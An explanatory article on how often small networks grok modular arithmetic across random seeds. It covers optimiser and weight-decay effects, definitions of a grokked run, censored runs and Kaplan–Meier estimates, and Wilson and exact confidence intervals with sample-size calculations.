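# How often grokking occurs across random seeds, and the slingshot mechanism

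## Grokking, random seeds and the optimiser

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data but does badly on other examples, then starts to get those right too after a long stretch of training with no apparent improvement. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned arithmetic tables.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can grok early, late or not at all. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on the same set of sums, and eleven grokked within 40,000 passes over the data. Researchers can estimate the probability of grokking under given conditions by repeating the run with many seeds. One proposed cause of grokking is the slingshot effect, an instability in the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training).

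### Filling in an arithmetic table

The usual task for studying grokking is modular addition. For a prime number p, the possible sums form a table with a row for every a from 0 to p − 1 and a column for every b in the same range. Each cell holds a + b mod p, the remainder when the sum is divided by p. With p = 7, the cell for 5 and 4 holds 2. With p = 97, the table has 9,409 cells. The experimenter trains the network on a random selection of cells and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without being told that 5 is next to 6, so it can learn about the numbers only from the equations they appear in. It can fit the training cells by memorising them, but to predict the others it has to learn to compute the operation.

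The best-known example comes from Power and colleagues, who trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on half of all the equations for division mod 97. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Stopping the run at 50,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

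The delay before generalisation depends heavily on coverage, the fraction of all possible inputs that is in the training set. On another task, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% held-out accuracy. At a coverage of 25–30%, removing 1% of the training data lengthened that time by 40–50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together, with little delay. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the network did not generalise within the steps allowed at any coverage up to 95%. Pronounced grokking typically occurs when the training set is only just large enough for the network to generalise in the time available, and small chance differences between runs probably matter near that boundary.

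### Loss, weight norm and the delay

For every input the network puts out one number per possible answer. These numbers are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities,

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log q_y$ over the training examples, where y is the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57.

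Cross-entropy keeps falling after accuracy has reached 100%. If the correct logit leads each of the 96 others by 10, the loss is about 0.004. If the lead doubles to 20, no answer changes, but the loss drops to about 0.0000002. Larger logits therefore still reduce the loss long after the network has stopped making mistakes, and the easiest way to get them is to increase the weights. This effect weakens as the network grows more confident, because the slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $q_y - 1$, which shrinks towards zero.

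The weight norm, $\lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$, measures the overall size of the weights θ. Weight decay counteracts its growth by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step.

Two early explanations of grokking rest on this opposition. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that a network with large weights quickly reaches a nearby solution that only memorises. In their view, weight decay then slowly reduces the weight norm to the level where generalising solutions lie, in a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained grokking in terms of the mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. In their account, the generalising circuit forms more slowly than the memorising one but produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so weight decay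 gradually shifts the network towards it.

Neither account has settled the question. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews eleven proposed mechanisms and concludes that no single one fully explains the behaviour; several may act at different stages of the same run. The survey lists three papers that found weight decay necessary and eight that found generalisation without it. The million-step curve for division also shows generalisation without weight decay, which Power and colleagues switched off for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. Something other than explicit weight decay must have moved that network off its memorised solution, and the optimiser is an obvious candidate.

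### Adam and AdamW

At each step the training program computes the gradient $g_t$, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Most grokking experiments use Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it by two moving averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

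Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides the average gradient by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the average squared gradient by $1-\beta_2^t$. It then uses the corrected averages, $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, to update each weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Kingma and Ba suggested a learning rate of α = 0.001, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Power and colleagues set β₂ to 0.98, so the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 50 steps instead of the last 1,000.

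Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so the length of a step hardly depends on how steep the loss is. A weight with a constant gradient of 0.0001 moves by almost exactly α per step, and it would move just as far if the gradient were a hundred times larger. The constant ε in the denominator starts to matter only when the gradient is about as small as ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is half of α at a gradient of 10⁻⁸ and about a hundredth of α at 10⁻¹⁰. Early in training ε only prevents division by zero, but long after memorisation, when the gradients have nearly vanished, it can determine whether the weights still move at full speed.

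AdamW differs from Adam in its treatment of weight decay. The older practice was to add a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. For plain gradient descent that is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence fails for Adam. The gradient of the penalty passes through the same division as everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients end up decaying less than the others. AdamW takes the decay out of the division. In the form that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, and that PyTorch's *AdamW*, the version in a popular software library, also follows, the update is

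$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where λ is the weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's own version does not multiply the decay term by α, so the same λ can mean very different things in different papers. Power and colleagues used λ = 1 with α = 0.001 for most of their experiments. In the common form this takes 0.1% off every weight per step and, if nothing opposed it, would halve the weights in about 700 steps. In the original form it would erase them at the first step. PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01, at the same learning rate, needs some 69,000 steps for the same halving. If the delay is inversely proportional to the decay, as Liu and colleagues argued, a difference of that size can easily decide whether a run groks before it ends.

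In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) define a slingshot as one cycle late in training in which the norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly, the training loss spikes and the norm then levels off. They found slingshots with Adam and similar optimisers, but not with plain gradient descent. In a close copy of the division experiment, again without weight decay, they saw grokking almost only when slingshots began. Slingshots may therefore trigger grokking when there is no weight decay, though this correlation does not prove that they do.

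### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In a grokking experiment, the sequence may determine the initial weights, the split of the table into training and held-out cells, and the order of the training examples, which the program processes in small batches, computing one gradient from each. It may also determine any noise the experimenter adds.

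The random seed cannot control rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A processor that splits a sum among many parallel units may combine the partial results in a different order, which can change the total, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) counted such effects in a library for graphics processors (GPUs) among the sources of randomness in training. In one test of a single operation, these effects changed the output by only 0.003%. Users can switch this source off, but doing so reduces speed by around 15%.

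These small differences accumulate. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared repeated runs with every seeded source of randomness held constant. The trained networks made identical predictions on a CPU, but on a GPU their weights drifted apart within 100 steps. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that identical seeds may not give the same results on a CPU and a GPU, and that PyTorch does not guarantee full reproducibility between releases. A published seed therefore identifies a run only together with the machine and software that produced it.

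A bigger problem is that studies use "seed" to mean different things. Power and colleagues drew a new random training set for every run. Opus and Lu used the same split for all 16 networks at a given coverage, but gave each network its own starting weights. In Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), every run started from the same published, already trained weights of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, and the seed determined the data split and the order of the batches.

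These designs measure different quantities. Suppose that on some task, half of all possible splits always lead to grokking and the other half never do. If an experimenter draws a new split for every seed, about 50% of runs will grok. With a single fixed split, the rate will be either 0% or 100%, depending on which split was drawn, and running more seeds will not reveal the problem. Opus and Lu faced a similar problem because they used a different split for each coverage, so they did not attribute the differences in their success rates to coverage.

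### A probability under stated conditions

The chance that a run groks can be written as

$$\Pr(T_\tau \le B),$$

where $T_\tau$ is the grokking time, the training step at which held-out accuracy first reaches a threshold τ, and B is the training budget, the number of steps after which the experimenter gives up. The probability is taken over whatever the seed varies, plus any rounding effects that the experimenter has left uncontrolled. It is a property of the whole arrangement, and nobody can observe it directly. What an experiment yields is a grok-rate, the share of its runs that grokked.

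The probability may change if any of the conditions change. Power and colleagues' division run counts as a success under its budget of 1,000,000 steps, but it would count as a failure under the 100,000 steps they used for most of their other experiments. The choice of τ can also change whether a run counts as a success. Ootani found that changing weight decay alone raised the grok-rate for one small addition task from 20% to 90%, and concluded that any statement of the form "this model groks this task with probability p" is implicitly conditional on the regularisation.

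The amount of training data also affects whether a run groks, and theory suggests that chance matters most at particular amounts. Varma and colleagues predicted a critical training set size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. Grokking should occur well above this size but not well below it. Close to it, training might settle on either circuit, depending on the random initial weights, or end in a mixture of the two, with held-out accuracy stuck partway up. Whether a run with such a mixture counts as grokking depends on the accuracy threshold.

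## Deciding whether and when a run has grokked

Researchers usually define grokking informally. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), they consider a run more "grokking-like" when the delay is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump is more abrupt. These are matters of degree, but counting the runs that grokked requires a yes-or-no rule, and different rules can give very different grok-rates for the same runs.

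### How a run can end

Some runs never fit the training data. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 97 with strong weight decay. All five seeds grokked with AdamW, but no seed did with plain gradient descent at the same settings, where weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had learned the training set.

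Other runs generalise without a delay. Truong and colleagues also trained a small network on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In all 15 runs, training and held-out accuracy both passed 95%, but held-out accuracy got there at the same time or slightly earlier. The grok-rate is 15 out of 15 if the rule only requires generalisation, and 0 out of 15 if it also requires a delay.

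The remaining runs fit the training data first. Some then generalise late, which is grokking in the strict sense. Some generalise only partly, with held-out accuracy settling between chance and the threshold, and some generalise but later lose the ability. Others have only memorised the training data when the experimenter stops them. These runs are censored, meaning that their grokking time, if they have one, is at some unknown point after the run was stopped.

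*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) shows the effect of these choices. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo different primes, using ten seeds for each of 1,736 combinations of size and prime. Of the 17,360 runs, 13,407 generalised after a delay, 3,583 generalised without one, and 370 remained unresolved. All but one of the unresolved runs had not fitted the training data.

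| What counts as success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The run generalises, with or without a delay | 16,990 of 17,360 | 97.9% |
| The run generalises after a delay | 13,407 of 17,360 | 77.2% |
| The same, leaving out unresolved runs | 13,407 of 16,990 | 78.9% |
| All ten seeds of a combination generalise after a delay | 1,102 of 1,736 | 63.5% |

These percentages differ only because of how the runs were counted. Each pools many sizes and primes, so none is the probability of grokking in a particular setting.

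### Thresholds and the length of the delay

Song and Ye recorded the first epoch (full pass through the training data) at which training accuracy reached 99%, and the first at which held-out accuracy reached 98%. The delay is the number of epochs between the two, or zero if held-out accuracy reached its threshold first. They set the held-out threshold lower to avoid counting networks as grokking when their held-out accuracy stayed just above 98% for many epochs before catching up with their training accuracy.

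Song and Ye used separate measurements of how fast networks memorise and generalise to predict the size of the smallest network that would grok with every seed. With the 98% threshold, the smallest such network was typically 32% smaller than predicted. Raising the threshold to 99% increased the typical gap to 51%, and they could no longer determine the network's size for one of the ten primes.

Under Song and Ye's rule, any positive delay counts as grokking, even a single epoch. For p = 97, an epoch is only ten weight updates, whereas Power and colleagues' division run needed almost a million. But Song and Ye's way of measuring accuracy probably shortened the delays. They measured training accuracy during each epoch, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) active, but held-out accuracy after the epoch, with dropout off. This makes a network look slower to fit its training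 data than it is. On random labels, measuring training accuracy after the epoch without dropout gave memorisation times two to fourteen times shorter. Some of the runs with zero delay might show a delay if both accuracies were measured the same way.

Requiring a delay in every seed also makes the result depend on the number of seeds. If each run has a 95% probability of grokking, all five runs in a set of five will grok 77% of the time, but all ten in a set of ten only 60%. When Song and Ye used only five of their ten seeds, 76 of the 1,736 combinations changed category. For the prime 199, none of the 19 network sizes they tested grokked with every seed, but 30 of the 190 runs grokked, including seven out of ten at one size. The rule suits a search for settings where grokking is consistent, but a setting that fails it may still have a high probability of grokking.

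Truong and colleagues used a threshold of 99% for both training and held-out accuracy. In their ten baseline runs, training accuracy reached 99% at step 800 in nine runs and step 1,200 in the other, and held-out accuracy followed between steps 1,600 and 2,200. All ten runs grokked if any delay is enough, but none did if held-out accuracy must take at least ten times as long as training accuracy to reach the threshold.

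Ootani counted a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy was at least 0.70, far above chance, and did not require generalisation to be delayed. Training accuracy led held-out accuracy by at most a few tenths during the transition, and there was no long period of pure memorisation. Ootani's grok-rates are therefore closer to rates of generalisation than to rates of delayed generalisation.

The threshold of 0.70 is also less demanding than it may seem. Ootani's weight-decay experiment used addition mod 10, which has only 100 possible sums. With 80 of them in the training set, at most 20 remain for testing. A network can pass with 14 correct answers out of 20, and raising the threshold to 0.80 asks for only two more. Ootani recalculated the grok-rates at that level:

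| Weight decay | Grok-rate at 0.70 | Grok-rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

A weight decay of 0.1 remains clearly the best. But a fifth of the runs at that setting had a best accuracy between the two thresholds, so the choice of threshold changes the estimated grokking rate by 20 percentage points. The order of the two weakest settings also reverses, although the differences between them are too small to mean much. The paper states that each setting had ten seeds, but ten seeds cannot produce rates of 27% or 17%, whereas 8 and 5 runs out of 30 would.

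If every run ended near chance or near 100% accuracy, any threshold in between would give the same grokking rate. An experimenter can check this by plotting the final accuracies of all runs before choosing a threshold. If many runs end in between, a single rate hides them, and the rates at several thresholds are more informative.

### Generalisation that does not last

A rule based on a run's best accuracy doesn't account for later drops. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training networks long after they had grokked. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, held-out accuracy averaged 97% in the grokked phase and later fell to an average of 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With a threshold of 70%, this network counts as a success if judged by its best accuracy, but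 not if judged by its average accuracy late in training. With a threshold of 99%, it may not count as a success even at its peak.

Prakash and Martin call this late loss "anti-grokking". They also observed it in a small language model that had to combine facts, and in a network trained without weight decay to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. The digit network still generalised well at about step 1,000,000, so a study that stopped there would have recorded a success. By step 10,000,000, its accuracy on new digits had fallen to 50% in the run they examined most closely.

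*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) distinguishes this collapse from "ungrokking", Varma and colleagues' term for a grokked network losing its ability to generalize after further training on a smaller dataset. In the late collapse, the training data stay the same and only the length of training changes.

How often this collapse happens is unclear. Prakash and Martin averaged ten runs for the digit network and only two for each of the other tasks. A weight decay of 0.01 made the digit network's collapse much milder but did not prevent it, so the frequency of collapse probably depends on regularisation, as the grok-rate does.

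Many grokking studies could not have detected a later collapse because they ended each run as soon as it grokked. Song and Ye stopped a run once both accuracies had reached 99%. Truong and colleagues also usually stopped after grokking, but they continued five runs for another 5,000 steps and found that the learned structure remained stable. That is a short time compared with Prakash and Martin's ten million steps. The first threshold crossing is enough to determine a grokking time, but testing whether generalisation lasts requires training for a further, stated number of steps and measuring again at the end.

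### Runs that stop too early

Truong and colleagues' learning-rate experiment illustrates the problem with censored runs. They trained networks on addition mod 97 with five seeds at each of five learning rates:

| Learning rate | Mean grokking time (steps) | Seeds that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 5 of 5 |
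| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 4 of 5 |

They limited most of their experiments to 50,000 steps but allowed up to 200,000 for the lowest learning rate. Given the spread they report, all four successful runs at that rate must have taken more than 65,000 steps, so the grok-rate would have been zero under the usual limit.

The mean of 100,350 steps covers only the four runs that grokked. If the fifth run lasted the full 200,000 steps, its grokking time must be longer than that, and the mean over all five is at least 120,000 steps. If the fifth run would never have grokked, the mean over all five is undefined.

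A mean over successful runs is biased downwards because the slowest runs are the most likely to be missing, and it can never exceed the training budget. The bias also makes slow and fast settings look more similar than they are, since slow settings lose more runs. Truong and colleagues' theory predicts that grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate if the weight norms stay the same. They report a good linear fit, but the mean time increased about 119-fold when the learning rate was reduced twentyfold, and including the missing run would move the result further from proportional. Their fitted line also gives a negative grokking time at the highest learning rate. They suggest that the norm at memorisation may change with the learning rate.

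Song and Ye also excluded unfinished runs from their average times. When they measured how long networks take to memorise random labels, 1,076 of 4,400 runs did not finish, and they note that the averages describe only what happens within the budget. They based their test for consistent grokking on the shortest delay among the ten seeds. This avoids part of the problem, because one seed with zero delay decides the result whatever the unfinished seeds would have done. When they tried the mean or median delay instead, they could not determine the result for any of the ten primes because of unfinished runs.

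### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients leave a study before its end. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses every run for as long as it was under observation. Suppose that $d_i$ runs grok at time $t_i$, and that $n_i$ runs were still in training and had not grokked just before. The estimated probability that a run has not grokked by time t is

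$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose ten runs have the same settings. Six grok, at 2,000, 3,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps. The experimenter stops two others at 4,000 steps and the last two at 10,000, before any of the four has grokked.

| Step | Runs still in training without grokking | Runs that grok | Estimated share not yet grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
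| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 9 | 2 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.56 × 3/4 = 0.42 |
| 9,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 × 2/3 = 0.28 |

The estimated probability of grokking by step 10,000 is 1 − 0.28, or 72%. The naive rate is lower, at six out of ten, or 60%, because it counts the two runs that stopped at 4,000 steps as failures. Leaving those two out gives six out of eight, or 75%, but ignores that they had not grokked in their first 4,000 steps.

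Of the five runs that continued past 4,000 steps, three grokked by step 10,000. If the two stopped runs had the same 3 in 5 chance, they would have added 1.2 successes on average, bringing the total to 7.2 out of 10, which is the 72% figure. With so few runs, this estimate has a large uncertainty.

The method also corrects the estimate of how long grokking takes. The six successful runs took 5,000 steps on average, but the estimated median for all runs is 8,000 steps, when the share that has not yet grokked first drops below one half.

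If all runs have the same budget, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at the end of that budget equals the ordinary grok-rate. The estimate helps when budgets differ, for example because a computing job ran out of time or the experimenter extended only some runs. It cannot estimate the grok-rate at times beyond the longest run.

The calculation assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their chance of grokking. A fixed time limit normally meets this condition, but abandoning runs that look hopeless makes the estimate too high, because those runs are less likely to grok than the ones that continue. Truong and colleagues, for example, recommend ending a run, or increasing its weight decay, if its squared weight norm at memorisation is no more than twice the level at which they expect it to settle. This may save computing time, but it would bias a Kaplan–Meier estimate based on the same runs.

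If the definition of grokking requires a delay, runs that generalise immediately need separate treatment. They can no longer grok, and treating them as censored would wrongly assume that they still could. The experimenter can either estimate the time to generalisation of any kind, or keep these runs in the total and count immediate generalisation as a separate outcome.

### "Never" and "not yet"

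Truong and colleagues classified weight decays of 0.001 and 0.01 as not grokking because none of ten seeds grokked at either value within 15,000 steps. But those runs may well have stopped too early. Grokking took 12,700 steps on average at a weight decay of 0.1, and their theory implies that weaker decay usually delays it. At a weight decay of 2, where they trained for longer, three of ten seeds grokked, after almost 44,000 steps on average, and a 15,000-step limit would have missed all three.

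However large the training budget B, results up to step B cannot show whether the remaining runs will grok later or never. In the worked example, 28% of runs have not grokked by step 10,000. Perhaps none of them ever will, or perhaps each has a 5% chance of grokking in every further 1,000 steps. By step 100,000, the grok-rate would be 72% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, but the data up to step 10,000 hardly distinguish the two.

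Statisticians sometimes handle this with a model that includes a fraction π of cases in which the event never happens. Applied to grokking, it reads

$$\Pr(T_\tau > t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\, S_g(t),$$

where $S_g(t)$ is the probability that a run which will eventually grok has not yet done so by time t. As t grows, $S_g(t)$ falls to zero and the curve levels off at π.

The model assumes that there are two groups of runs. If every run instead has a constant chance of grokking at each step, π is zero and a longer budget always raises the grok-rate. To estimate π, the experimenter also has to assume a particular shape for $S_g$ or follow the runs until nearly all the eventual grokkers have grokked. A long flat stretch after the last success, with many runs still in training, is evidence that they have done so, but not proof. The worked example has no such stretch, because only two runs continued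 beyond step 9,000, and only for another 1,000 steps.

Concluding that a run will never grok therefore requires evidence about the training process itself. For example, more steps cannot help if the weights have stopped changing entirely and nothing in the remaining training can move them again. Without such evidence, an experimenter can still report the estimated probability of grokking by each step up to the longest training budget. This assumes nothing about later steps.

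## Choosing the number of seeds and stating the uncertainty

Many grokking studies use ten runs per setting, so few that the measured grok-rate can vary widely by chance. If the true probability of grokking is 50%, only about a quarter of ten-seed experiments will have exactly five runs that grok. In about a third, the grok-rate will be at most 30% or at least 70%.

### The binomial model

The standard model treats each run as a toss of the same biased coin. Each run groks with probability p, and the number of successes X in n runs follows the binomial distribution,

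$$\Pr(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The observed rate X/n then has an average of p and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

The binomial model assumes that the runs are independent and have the same settings, and that the experimenter fixed the accuracy threshold and training budget before seeing the results. If the experimenter tries several thresholds and reports only the most favorable one, the binomial formula doesn't account for that selection. Runs that end before grokking occurs (censored runs) count as failures if all runs have the same training budget; otherwise, the Kaplan–Meier estimate should replace the simple rate.

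Only separate training runs increase the sample size, n. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, one condition had no successes in eight runs, which left an upper limit of 36.9% on the success rate. Adding questions to the 200-question evaluation would make the measurement of each run more accurate, but it would not increase n, and neither would testing the same run at several checkpoints.

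Runs that share a data split are not fully independent if the aim is to estimate the rate over all possible splits. Suppose an experimenter trains m networks on each split, and the outcomes of two networks on the same split have a correlation of ρ. N runs in total are then worth only about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 runs on five splits are worth about 21 runs that each have their own split.

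### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true probability in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of runs. It is unsuitable for grok-rates because ten successes in ten runs give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the true rate could be lower.

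The formula is also unreliable at moderate rates. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true probability of 50%, its interval contained that value 95.1% of the time with 17 runs but only 91.9% with 40. The statistics package SAS still prints this interval by default, according to PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide by statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry.

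For 40 runs or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a very similar one that requires software. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, using the standard deviation that p itself would imply. Its limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

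Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the success rate after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. For nine successes in ten runs, the centre is 10.92/13.84 = 0.789 and the half-width is 0.193, so the interval runs from 60% to 98%.

| Runs that grokked | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% | 55.5–99.7% |
| 2 of 10 | 5.7–51.0% | 2.5–55.6% |
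| 74 of 300 | 20.1–29.8% | 19.9–29.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 56.6–100% | 47.8–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72.2–100% | 69.2–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% | 0–30.8% |
| 28 of 30 | 78.7–98.2% | 77.9–99.2% |

The count of 74 in 300 comes from one of Ootani's experiments. Its observed rate is close to that of 2 in 10, but its Wilson interval is less than a quarter as wide. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

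### Clean sweeps and exact intervals

When all runs grok, the Wilson lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). After five successes in five runs, the limit is 57%. A setting that groks 57% of the time would produce five successes in five runs in about 6% of experiments. Raising the limit to 95% requires 73 successes in 73 runs. When no run groks, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), so ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a grokking probability of up to 28%.

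The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval in the table uses the binomial distribution directly. After x successes, the lower limit is the success probability p at which x or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the p at which x or fewer would. For ten out of ten, the lower limit solves p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69.2%. Most other cases require software. NIST's *Confidence intervals* has a worked example for checking the code, with a 90% interval of 7.1% to 40.1% for 4 out of 20.

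The exact interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. It is wider as a result, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall well below that when the true probability is near 0 or 1, as it often is in grokking experiments. Suppose the true probability is 98.3% and the experimenter runs ten seeds. If one run fails, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 98.2%, just below the true value, and further failures lower it more. At least one run will fail about 16% of the time, so the interval contains the true probability only about 84% of the time.

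The Wilson interval is therefore a good default for describing a rate. The exact interval is better for claiming that a setting almost always or almost never groks, especially with few seeds.

### A paper that reports its intervals

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, give exact intervals alongside results that held in every run. They measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions, and proposed that it drops before grokking. In their main experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition mod 97 from 20% of the table. All ten seeds grokked within 50,000 steps, and the entropy dropped before grokking in every one. They correctly give the interval for ten out of ten as 69.2% to 100%, and advise readers to interpret statements about "100% of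 runs" with that interval in mind.

One control experiment blended the internal representations of different examples during training while keeping the weight norm on its usual course. Of 30 seeds, 28 grokked within the budget. The paper reports an interval of 78.1% to 99.2%, but the lower limit should be 77.9%, because at p = 0.781 the probability of 28 or more successes is 2.6% rather than the required 2.5%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

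The rest of the paper is less consistent. Truong and colleagues also trained five seeds on each of three arithmetic operations, and all 15 runs grokked. They considered five seeds sufficient because the entropy level at which grokking occurred varied by less than 3% in preliminary runs. With so little variation, five seeds can give a precise estimate of the entropy level, but not of the grokking probability, which could be as low as 48% for any one operation. In their experiment on permutations, all ten seeds grokked, but their rule detected the entropy drop beforehand in only five. The exact interval for the detection rate is 19% to 81%. They attribute the misses to grokking that came too quickly for the rule to work.

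The paper reports a correlation of −0.248 between weight norm and entropy, but the 95% interval it gives, −0.049 to 0.050, is clearly wrong because it excludes the estimate. That interval is roughly the range chance would produce around zero with 1,556 independent measurements. The paper's 1,556 measurements come from only ten runs, so they aren't independent, and an interval of that width would be too narrow even if it were centred correctly.

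### Runs needed for a given precision

To estimate a probability to within ±w, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

runs. Near p = 0.5, that is about 96 runs for ±10 percentage points and 384 for ±5. The calculation requires a guess at p, but as the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* points out, p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. Planning for p = 0.5 is therefore always safe. At p = 0.9, about 35 runs are enough for ±10 points, although the interval will be lopsided.

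Checking a published rate can take fewer runs. NIST's *Sample sizes required* treats this as a test of one proportion against a fixed value. Suppose a paper reports a grok-rate of 90%, but the true probability is 70%. By the normal approximation, about 24 runs give an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% significance level. This calculation treats the published 90% as exact, but a rate estimated from ten seeds may be off by 20 points or more.

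### Telling two settings apart

Comparing two uncertain rates takes more runs. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with separate seeds for each setting, the required number of runs per setting is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Telling a rate of 50% from one of 80% takes about 36 runs per setting, and telling 25% from 35% takes about 326. For rates of 8% and 6%, the formula gives 2,551 per group, close to the 2,554 that the commercial software JMP gives in its *Example of the Two Sample Proportions Calculator*. Running both settings on the same seeds can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed.

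With ten seeds per setting, the chance of detecting a difference between grokking rates of 50% and 80% is about 32%. Ootani treats differences below about 30 points at ten seeds as noise, but that cut-off is too low for unpaired runs. For a result to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the observed rates must differ by at least 50 points, and some 50-point differences are still not enough. For example, 5 out of 10 against 10 out of 10 is significant, but 4 out of 10 against 9 out of 10 falls just short.

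Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a run groks, are much noisier than the scores that most machine-learning studies compare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes 16 seeds per setting, and a 2-point improvement takes about 99. When the probability of grokking is near 50%, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.5, ten times larger, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570 runs per setting.

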